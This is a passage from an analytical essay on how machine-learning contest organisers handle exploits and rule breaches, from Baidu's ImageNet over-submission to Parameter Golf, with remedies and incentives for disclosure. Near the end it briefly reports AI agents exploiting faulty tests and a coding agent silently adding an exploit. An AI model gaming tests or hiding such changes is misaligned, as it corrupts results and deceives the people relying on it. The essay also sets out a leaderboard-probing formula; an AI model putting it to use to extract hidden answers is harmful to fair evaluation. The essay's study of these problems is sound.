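ImageNet's annual contest was the leading test of image recognition in 2015. Entrants could submit predictions to its test server only twice a week. That June, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November and 13 May, when the limit allowed each team about 48.

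The team's leader, Ren Wu, argued that the limit applied to each person. The blog post *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes his calculation that five authors could have made about 260 submissions. The wording he cited, "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", is a little ambiguous, since "you" could mean a person or a team. But the team exceeded even a per-person limit when it made more than 40 submissions in five days in March. Five people could have made at most 20, even if those days fell in two different weeks. His reading also doesn't explain why five authors needed 30 accounts.

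AIwire (2015) gives Baidu's reported error rate as 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google. The extra submissions mattered partly because each gave Baidu another chance at a lucky score. With 100,000 test images, luck typically moves an error rate near 5% by about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good entries had independent luck, the best would look roughly 0.19 points better than average, which is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead. Luck probably contributed less, because similar networks make many of the same mistakes. But the team could also have increased its advantage by using feedback from the submissions to tune its network to the test.

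*Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) reports that the organisers asked Baidu to stay out of the contest for a year and told the team that comparing its results with others' would be unfair. The submission limit existed to keep results comparable, and Baidu had exceeded it by a factor of four, so the organisers did not have to prove how much the extra submissions had helped. VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge* reports that the team added an apology to its paper. Baidu then dismissed Wu. ImageNet (2015) promised to watch its server more closely.

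The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020 ended with a more doubtful penalty. Facebook and its partners offered $1,000,000 for programs that could recognise manipulated videos. The first prize was $500,000, according to Packt's *Introducing the competition*. Entrants could train on outside data if it was free to all participants and they disclosed it on the contest's forum before the deadline.

A team called All Faces Are Real led the preliminary standings of the Deepfake Detection Challenge. It had trained partly on a public collection of faces and on images from YouTube videos whose licence allowed commercial use. Facebook disqualified the top two teams' entries over their outside data. According to All Faces Are Real's account, quoted in Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent 'Deepfake Detection Challenge' Winner* (2020), Facebook and Kaggle accepted that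 the team had met the rule on outside data but said it had broken a separate rule on the documents winners must supply. Facebook wanted permission from the people shown in the images, whom the team could not identify.

Facebook had a serious reason to worry about consent. Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) explains that the company had built its own dataset with paid actors who had agreed to take part. But its objection had nothing to do with whether the team's program worked. The organisers ranked entries on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen, so the outside faces had probably made the program better at the task. The entry was therefore not an exploit, and Facebook could reject it only for breaking a rule.

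That rule was in the wrong place, because anyone who wanted to know what data to use would read the section on outside data, not the one on winners' paperwork. Selim Seferbekov, who won after the disqualifications, had asked how the organisers would check outside data, and another of his questions, about YouTube videos, went unanswered for three months. Synced adds that the terms allowed an entrant in a dispute to recover only actual expenses, up to $10. All Faces Are Real lost its claim to the first prize but still appears seventh in the final ranking, which may be why critics called the decision a "semi-disqualification".

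AIcrowd relied on the spirit of the rules in a contest for programs that learn to act in several simulated environments. Some entries checked the environment's name and behaved differently in each one. In a forum post, jyotish, in *[Announcement] Environment specific logic is not allowed*, called this "against the spirit of the competition", because the organisers wanted one general approach that worked the same way in every environment. Reviewers would read the code and invalidate any entry with such checks.

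The post made one exception, which let a program use the name to find the highest and lowest possible rewards in an environment. Entrants could then compare a permitted use of the name with a forbidden one, much like the examples in AlgoPerf's rules. When a participant asked whether AIcrowd would rescore the offending entries, jyotish answered that it would leave them off the leaderboard. Teams that had relied on the names lost that work, but another participant was glad to have read the announcement before starting on the same idea. AIcrowd was stricter here than in the ARC challenge, where it tolerated entries that looked for a network's name.

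A broad clause does not help entrants if nobody applies it. In December 2022 Zindi ran a small contest to reorder the shuffled pages of a puzzle novel. Entrants worked out where some pages belonged by submitting guesses and watching their scores. The final ranking also counted those pages, so anyone could write the known answers into an entry. Zindi's rules let it disqualify entries for using leaks or for any practice that reduced a solution's value. The day before the contest closed, an entrant asked in *Hardcoded solutions clarification* (2022) whether this covered the known answers. Other entrants disagreed, and one compared the practice to giving a chess program a book of openings. Zindi never replied in the thread, so entrants had to choose between giving up points and risking disqualification.

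### Patterns in the decisions

The table covers the eight disputes with the clearest outcomes.

| Dispute | What the text said | Decision | Who bore the cost | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southampton, 2004 | Teams allowed, no limit on size | Win stood | Entrants with one program | Cap of 20 programs, and a league for individuals |
| Santander, 2018 | Predict the hidden values | Contest continued with the leak | Entrants who had not found it | None known |
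| TokenMonster, 2025 | Do not change the tokens | Displayed, but not as a record | The entrant | None |
| Speedrun records 22–25, 2025 | Average loss of at most 3.28 | Upheld at about 3.281 | Nobody obvious | Record 26 met the target again |
| Speedrun timing, 2025 | Some preparation untimed | Record 21 kept and retimed | Mainly the organisers | Stricter timing |
| Baidu, 2015 | Two submissions a week | Excluded for a year | Baidu's team | Closer monitoring |
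| Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2020 | Outside data must be free and disclosed | Leading entries disqualified | The disqualified teams | None known |
| AIcrowd environments | Spirit of the competition | Offending entries removed | Teams that used the names | Written ban with one exception |

These cases are known because somebody complained or an organiser wrote an explanation, and three of them come from the same contest. They are therefore not a random sample and cannot show how often organisers disqualify entries. They also leave out every exploit that nobody noticed. They are more useful as examples of what organisers can do and what tends to go wrong.

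How organisers treated an entry did not reliably depend on how clearly it broke the written rules. TokenMonster earned a place on the contest's main page despite breaking a plain rule, while All Faces Are Real lost a chance at $500,000 even though it met the rule on outside data. The stakes may explain part of this difference. Speedrunners compete for recognition, so the organisers could display an ineligible run without depriving anyone of money. Facebook had to give the prize to somebody and may also have worried about its own legal position.

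Organisers were more forgiving when they had helped cause the problem. Kendall had invited teams, and Jordan had changed the constants that spoiled the later records. SPEC was similarly lenient with the companies that had used Intel's compiler. Baidu's team, the only one that had used dozens of accounts to get around a limit, received the harshest penalty.

Several of the worst disputes began with a question that the organisers had answered vaguely or not at all. Slany and Kienreich had asked about groups before they entered 11,110 clones, and Seferbekov had asked about YouTube videos months before Facebook disqualified a team for using them. OpenAI made the same mistake in Parameter Golf when it left the question about causal SLOT open. With an early answer, entrants would have known what they were risking before they did the work.

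## Changing the rules midway or letting the exploit stand

On 27 March 2026, OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026), the public list of entries to Parameter Golf, included a claimed score of 0.00000035 bits per byte, which would compress a gigabyte of text to about 44 bytes. Ordinary entries on the same page were listed at about 1.14 and 1.19. Organisers who find a score like this halfway through a contest can let it stand, which makes honest entrants fall in the ranking, or change what counts, which may invalidate weeks of work by people who thought the technique was permitted.

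### The case for tolerance

People who want an exploit to stand usually rely on three premises:

1. Entrants spent time and money on the strength of the published rules.
2. Finding out what the rules allow is a skill, and a contest should reward skill.
3. Organisers who can rewrite the rules after seeing the entries can choose the winner.

They conclude that an entry should keep its score if it broke no rule when its author submitted it.

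In *A reflection on leaderboard probing and final evaluation* (2026), an entrant in a Zindi contest asked the organisers not to apply "criteria introduced only after the deadline". The contest, which offered $10,000 for predicting solar radiation, had closed on 24 May. The entrant had finished third and posted on 19 June, while the organisers were still reviewing code. The entrant had treated feedback from the public leaderboard as fair to use. According to the post, no rule explicitly prohibited this, and participants had discussed it openly without any warning from the organisers.

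Leaderboard probing can reveal hidden answers exactly. Suppose a contest scores entries by mean squared error over n rows. An entrant predicts 0 for one row, then submits again with that prediction changed to a and everything else the same. If the error changes by Δ, the true value for that row is

y = (a² − nΔ) / 2a.

For example, with 1,000 rows and a = 10, a rise of 0.04 in the error means the true value is 3, so the entrant has found one answer without learning anything about sunlight.

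Entrants rely on published rules, and redoing work takes time and money. The legal economist Shavell (2008) argues that lawmakers should therefore change rules less often than they would if everyone were starting afresh, and should sometimes exempt people who complied with the old rule. Adjusting to a new rule costs money, but the only benefit is the improvement over compliance with the old one. Suppose a factory has a filter that removes 90% of its smoke, and the law starts to require 95%. The factory has to buy a new filter to remove only five percentage points more.

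Only part of this argument applies to exploits. An entrant who has to rebuild an entry bears a burden, as the factory does. But the old filter was already cleaning the air, whereas an exploit never supported the purpose claim, so the organisers lose nothing useful by correcting it. Shavell's argument is a better defence of entrants who used a legitimate technique that the organisers later disliked, such as sampling in the ARC challenge.

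Kaplow took a stricter view in 1986. As Adler summarises it in *Legal Transitions*, exemptions from a desirable new rule are generally a mistake, and applying the rule fully retroactively may even be right. People who expect an exemption have less reason to prepare for good changes. Similarly, a contest entrant who expects to keep the score from an exploit has a reason to build one. Kaplow also thought that people could insure themselves against legal change if insurance markets worked well. Entrants can't buy insurance against a contest ruling, but they can keep an honest entry in reserve.

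*Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* disputes Kaplow's conclusion for certain tax changes and argues for guaranteeing that existing arrangements keep their old tax treatment. Without that guarantee, a government could attract an investment with a tax break and withdraw it once the investor had paid. A contest organiser can do the same by encouraging a technique, waiting for entrants to develop it and then banning it. An organiser who expressly invited a technique should let existing entries keep their scores, or at least compensate the entrants otherwise.

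A contest is supposed to reward the skill named in its purpose claim, and probing a leaderboard is a different skill from forecasting solar radiation. Finding a loophole does take skill, but most people who use one may not have found it themselves, because an agent can copy the code in minutes once it is public. Skill at finding loopholes is a better reason to pay the first person who finds one than to give a high score to everyone who uses it.

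The danger that organisers will choose the winner is harder to answer. Fuller thought that laws normally apply only to the future, but that a retroactive law was not a contradiction. He worried about people coming to expect retroactive laws. He imagined a monarch who leaves the country in anarchy and declares every six months that everything done so far was legal. The threat of such statutes "robs every law on the books of some of its significance". Fuller later accepted that retroactive laws are sometimes an "indispensable" cure, according to Ius & Iustitium's *The Moral Rule Against Retroactivity*. By this reasoning, a contest can survive one well-explained correction but not weekly corrections.

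Fuller's example is also a problem for those who would let an exploit stand, because his monarch's statute forgives people. His real case was a German law of July 1934 that retroactively declared Hitler's killings of fellow Nazis legal. A contest is trivial by comparison, but its organisers can also favour someone with a pardon. If an entry broke a written rule and the organisers waive that rule afterwards, everyone who obeyed it is worse off. Waldron lists stability and "congruence" among Fuller's principles of law. Stability is a reason not to invent a new rule midway, and congruence, which means that officials apply the rules they published, is a reason to enforce the existing ones.

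### The case for change

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. A score that no longer supports the purpose claim is worthless to everyone.
2. Honest entrants lose most if the exploit stays.
3. A published spirit clause warned entrants that organisers might reject such scores.

Organisers should measure how much an exploit distorts the scores before deciding that a leaderboard is useless. A score of 0.00000035 bits per byte is worthless as a measure of a language model, but many exploits do less damage. The disputed Intel optimisation raised overall SPEC scores by only a few per cent, so a customer who knew about it could subtract roughly the right amount. An exploit that helps every entry equally can leave the ranking intact, though the scores will be too good.

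Honest entrants usually lose from an exploit, because the number of prizes is fixed and each one an exploit wins leaves fewer for them. Their losses are spread over many people, while a ban hurts a few people badly. Maio had about five dollars left in his computing account when OpenAI disallowed n-gram caches. He lost his best score, although he thought the ban should have moved another of his entries, which used no cache, to the top of the purely neural ones.

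A correction can also hurt people who never used the exploit. In AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions*, a discussion thread for the ARC challenge, an entrant reported submitting the same code on consecutive days and getting a much higher running-time penalty on the second day, although the operation counts and running times were the same. AIcrowd explained there that an internal update had changed how it divided running time into categories, and that it had regraded all the entries received up to that point. Regrading kept the scores comparable, but advance notice would have saved entrants from having to work out what had changed.

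How much warning a spirit clause gives depends on its wording. ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, ran a preview contest in 2025 for agents that play unfamiliar games. The terms in *ARC AGI 3 Preview Agents* let the organisers change the prize terms at any time to "more accurately reflect the spirit of the prize as designed", and gave them full discretion over rule changes and the allocation of prizes. Entrants therefore knew that the rules could change, but not which techniques were at risk.

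AIcrowd gave a more useful warning at the start of Phase 1 of the ARC challenge. It promised to re-evaluate every entry made until then if feedback led to major changes in how it counted computation before the final version of the scorer. Entrants therefore knew from the first day that their scores were provisional. Roman law allowed something similar. Ius & Iustitium quotes a rule in Justinian's law code that new laws do not apply to past acts unless they expressly provide for "cases that are still pending". An organiser who wants to apply rule changes to existing entries should say so before anyone submits one.

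Organisers can also weaken a spirit clause by watching entrants use a technique for weeks without comment, because people reasonably infer that the organisers permit it. The clause is strongest when organisers post a notice as soon as they become suspicious, even if they need more time to decide.

### Clarifying a rule or making a new one

Organisers often call a midway change a clarification. The label matters because a clarification explains what the rules already required, so it can fairly apply to entries already submitted, while a new rule adds a requirement that entrants did not have to meet before.

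Courts face a similar problem when they overrule an earlier decision. They normally apply the new reading to every case still pending, whereas a new statute usually applies only to the future. One traditional justification is that judges declare what the law already was. Beswick (2025) argues in *The Declaratory Theory of Judicial Law-Making* that this is compatible with judges making law. A contest ruling can likewise partly declare what a rule already meant and partly make a new one, as would a ruling on whether Hart's ban on vehicles in the park covers bicycles.

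As a practical test, a ruling is a clarification if most competent entrants could have predicted it from the published text and purpose claim on the day the disputed entry arrived. It is a new rule if it contains a number or an exception that nobody could have worked out.

OpenAI's ruling on n-gram caches was a clarification by this test, because the caches' scores were not valid measurements of bits per byte. OpenAI's terms also required each project to "function as depicted", which arguably excluded a program that compressed text less well than its author claimed. Limiting ARC entrants to one processor core was a new rule, because nobody could have derived that number from the earlier text. A ruling on SLOT would have fallen in between, since entrants could reasonably disagree about whether the score-first rule covered it.

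The distinction also affects what organisers may do to the entrant. In *Calder v. Bull*, the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids retroactive punishments but not other retroactive laws, though these may be unwise. Correcting a score is more like the second kind of law. Banning someone from next year's contest is a punishment, and organisers should reserve it for conduct that was clearly against the rules at the time. *Getting to the Rule of Law* explains that Fuller objected to retrospective laws partly because they fail to respect the people judged by them. An organiser can remove an invalid score and still make clear that the entrant did nothing dishonest.

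### Nine remedies

Organisers have more choices than leaving an exploit alone or disqualifying everyone who used it:

| Remedy | Suitable when | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | It hardly changes the ranking | Entrants who avoid it |
| Ban it from a date | Honest entries can still beat the older scores | Later entrants |
| Remove past entries | Organisers can identify all of them | Their authors, especially near the deadline |
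| Rescore everyone | Organisers have the code and can run it without the exploit | Organisers, and entrants who designed around the old scorer |
| Split the leaderboard | Recognition matters more than money | Entrants who have to share attention or prizes |
| Price the exploited resource | Organisers can measure how much each entry used | Honest entrants who need some of it |
| Change at a phase boundary | Another phase is coming soon | Honest entrants in the current phase, and anyone who has to rewrite code |
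| Replace the test data | The exploit depends on the old data | Organisers, and entrants who have to wait |
| Pay for disclosure | Organisers can check reports quickly | The sponsor |

Banning an exploit from a set date onward is easy to announce but often leaves a record that nobody can beat. If a sorting program used a trick to finish in 35 seconds, and the best program without it takes 70, the 35-second record stands and later entrants can't use the trick to beat it. Organisers who choose this remedy should usually start a new record table at the same time.

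Rescoring avoids this problem, but organisers need to plan for it by collecting each entry's code and securing enough computing power to run everything again. If they collect only predictions, they cannot find out what an entry would have predicted had there been no leak. SPEC's rules allow rescoring. It may remove a benchmark, republish old results under a new metric or require the original tester to run the test again. If a rule changes substantially, SPEC also announces a transition period for testers to move gradually to the new requirement.

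Some remedies work only against particular exploits. New test data would defeat leaderboard probing, because the answers an entrant had learned would no longer be in the test, but it would not help with a faulty meter. A penalty can deal with a faulty meter if it is at least as large as the advantage the exploit gives. ARC's first penalty for running time was too small.

A phase boundary lets organisers make large changes with little unfairness, because entrants have to prepare new entries anyway. For Phase 2 of the ARC challenge, AIcrowd made everyone accept the updated rules before submitting. During the first week, up to ten failed submissions a day did not count against a team's normal allowance. This helped entrants with the work of adapting, which organisers often forget when they apologise for a change. However, if organisers wait for the next phase, the exploit can still decide the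 results of the current one.

Organisers can combine these remedies. They could pay the person who reported an exploit, rescore every entry without it and display the original scores in a separate table. This would cost more than a ban, but entrants who used the exploit would keep credit for any honest work in their entries.

### One leaderboard, three winners

A hypothetical contest shows how much the choice of remedy matters. It ranks programs by how long they take to sort a set of hidden lists. The scorer runs each program once untimed to warm up the computer, then times it on the same lists. A program can therefore save some answers during the warm-up and reuse them in the timed run, though the memory limit stops it from saving them all.

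On day 20, the organisers post a warning that they are investigating saved answers and may disallow them. Entries close on day 30. The organisers then run every program again, this time warming up on one set of lists and timing it on another:

| Entrant | Day submitted | Saves answers | Original time (seconds) | Time with separate lists (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno | 24 | Yes | 35 | 68 |
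| Asha | 12 | Yes | 41 | 80 |
| Chloe | 9 | No | 72 | 72 |
| Dev | 18 | No | 75 | 75 |
| Elif | 27 | No | 90 | 90 |

The prizes are $6,000, $3,000 and $1,000. Four of the remedies produce these results:

| Remedy | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | Bruno | Asha | Chloe |
| Ban it from day 20 | Asha | Chloe | Dev |
| Remove both entries | Chloe | Dev | Elif |
| Rescore everyone | Bruno | Chloe | Dev |

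The ban from day 20 protects Asha, who relied on the rules and submitted before the warning. But it gives first prize to a program that is slower than three of the other four when it does all its work in the timed run. The result is no use to anyone looking for a fast sorting program. Asha has a reasonable claim not to be punished, but the organisers can honour it without treating 41 seconds as a real time.

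Removing both entries gives the prize to Chloe, who followed the purpose of the contest throughout. It also discards Bruno's sorting method, which even without the exploit is four seconds faster than hers. If the organisers had found the problem on day 20, they could have removed Asha's entry and told everyone to submit corrected versions. Bruno would probably have won with an honest entry, and nobody would have had to argue about his saved answers.

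Rescoring best supports the claim that the winner sorts quickly, but Bruno loses nothing by ignoring the warning, since he wins either way. The organisers might want to deny him the money, but they had written only that they "may" disallow saved answers, so he risked his score without breaking a ban. If they had wanted to disqualify people for continuing, they should have posted a clear prohibition on day 20.

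Pricing the exploit depends on the charge. Bruno moved 33 seconds of work into the warm-up and Asha moved 39. If t is an entry's original time, m the work it moved and k the fraction that the organisers charge for, its new score is

t + km.

At k = 0.5, Bruno scores 51.5 and Asha 60.5, so both still beat Chloe. Asha falls behind Chloe only when k is above about 0.79. At k = 1, the scores are the same as if the organisers had rescored everyone. A low value of k would still give Asha $3,000 for a slower program, even though it would look like a compromise.

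Organisers could instead split the leaderboard, with Bruno winning the unrestricted table and Chloe winning the table for entries that saved nothing. That would work well if Bruno and Chloe were competing for recognition. With one $6,000 prize, the organisers would still have to decide how much of it each winner should get.

Chloe would receive $1,000, $3,000 or $6,000 for the same program, depending on the remedy. The organisers should therefore choose the remedy before they calculate who benefits, or at least ask somebody who hasn't seen the names to choose it.

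### Getting entrants to report exploits

If organisers remove exploits without rewarding the people who report them, entrants have a reason to keep quiet. Someone who finds a loophole on day 5 of a 30-day competition could report it and lose the advantage, use it at once and give the organisers 25 days to notice, or prepare an entry in secret and submit it in the last hour.

A simple calculation shows how large a reward would have to be. Let V be the prize money an entrant expects if the exploit succeeds, H the money they expect from an honest entry, q the chance that the organisers catch a last-minute exploit, and b the reward for reporting it. Suppose that a caught entrant can fall back on the honest entry. Hiding the exploit is then worth

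(1 − q)V + qH,

and reporting it is worth H + b. Reporting pays better when

b > (1 − q)(V − H).

If V is $6,000 and H is $1,000, organisers with a 50% chance of catching the exploit would have to offer a reward of more than $2,500 for disclosure. If the chance is 90%, any reward above $500 is enough. Careful review after the deadline therefore reduces the reward needed. With no reward, reporting never pays in this example unless the organisers are certain to catch the exploit.

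Organisers could offer a smaller reward if they also disqualified a caught entrant's honest entry. At a 90% chance of detection, hiding an exploit would be worth only $600, less than the $1,000 expected from competing honestly. But this penalty would be unfair to someone who did not realise a technique was an exploit, or whose coding agent added it without telling them. Organisers should use it only when they have good evidence that the entrant knew they were using an exploit.

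The calculation leaves out reputation, conscience and the possibility that a rival will report the exploit first, all of which make reporting more attractive. Researchers do not seem to have measured how people in automated competitions respond to rewards for disclosure. In Gomez's experiment, AI agents used fewer exploits when they had a way to report faulty tests, but they were not competing for money. mliston's disclosure in the ARC challenge is encouraging, but we can't tell from one example how many other entrants kept quiet.

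Rewards for reporting loopholes encourage people to hunt for them, which is what organisers want before a contest opens. A warm-up round that rewarded fault reports and gave no prize for the score could remove many exploits before anyone had relied on them. Critics object that rewards distract people from working on the problem, and this objection is stronger during the contest. Agents can also search the scorer with little effort and submit hundreds of weak reports, which somebody then has to read.

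Organisers can reduce this cost by paying only for the first report that includes a working demonstration. The amount should depend on how much the fault could change the ranking, so that ten trivial faults are not worth more than one serious one. In Phase 2 of the ARC challenge, AIcrowd told entrants who thought an operation had the wrong charge to "report it rather than working around the accounting". It asked for a short piece of code, the expected count and the observed count, which together take minutes to check.

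If the scorer is open-source, someone could contribute code with a hidden fault and later claim a reward for finding it, so organisers should not reward contributors for finding faults in their own changes. Someone could also report an exploit while continuing to use it. Organisers should require the reporter to withdraw any entry that depends on the exploit, and should fix the fault before publishing the details.

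### Five questions, in order

1. **Does the exploit destroy the purpose claim?** Run a few leading entries with and without it. If the order barely changes, organisers can publish what they found, leave the scores alone and fix the fault in the next contest. If the winner changes, or the scores no longer measure what they are supposed to, the exploit should not decide the prizes.

2. **Was the ruling foreseeable?** Look at the text that was available on the day of each entry, including answers on forums. If a careful entrant could have predicted the ruling, it can apply to old entries. If not, the organisers should avoid penalties and offset the loss where they can, for example with extra submissions, computing credits or a separate listing. They may still have to correct the scores, because an entrant's good faith does not make a wrong number right.

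3. **Can the organisers rescore old entries?** If they can, this is usually the best remedy, since it removes the advantage and keeps the honest work. If they have only predictions, they may need new test data. When neither is possible, they have to choose between removing the affected entries and showing them separately.

4. **How much time is left?** With several weeks to go, entrants can rebuild their work, so a prompt ruling matters more than a perfect one. With two days left, the organisers should extend the deadline for everyone or postpone the change to the next phase. After the deadline, they should limit themselves to clarifications and to corrections that they had promised in advance.

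5. **Who decides if the organiser has a stake?** Sponsors often care who wins. OpenAI ran Parameter Golf partly to find talented researchers, and the Alignment Research Center wanted to improve on its own estimation algorithms. Neither interest shows that a ruling was biased, but each gives a losing entrant a reason to ask. The organiser should disclose its interest and let someone without one choose the remedy, working from descriptions of the techniques with the names and ranks removed. That person should write down the decision and the reasons before anyone recalculates the leaderboard.
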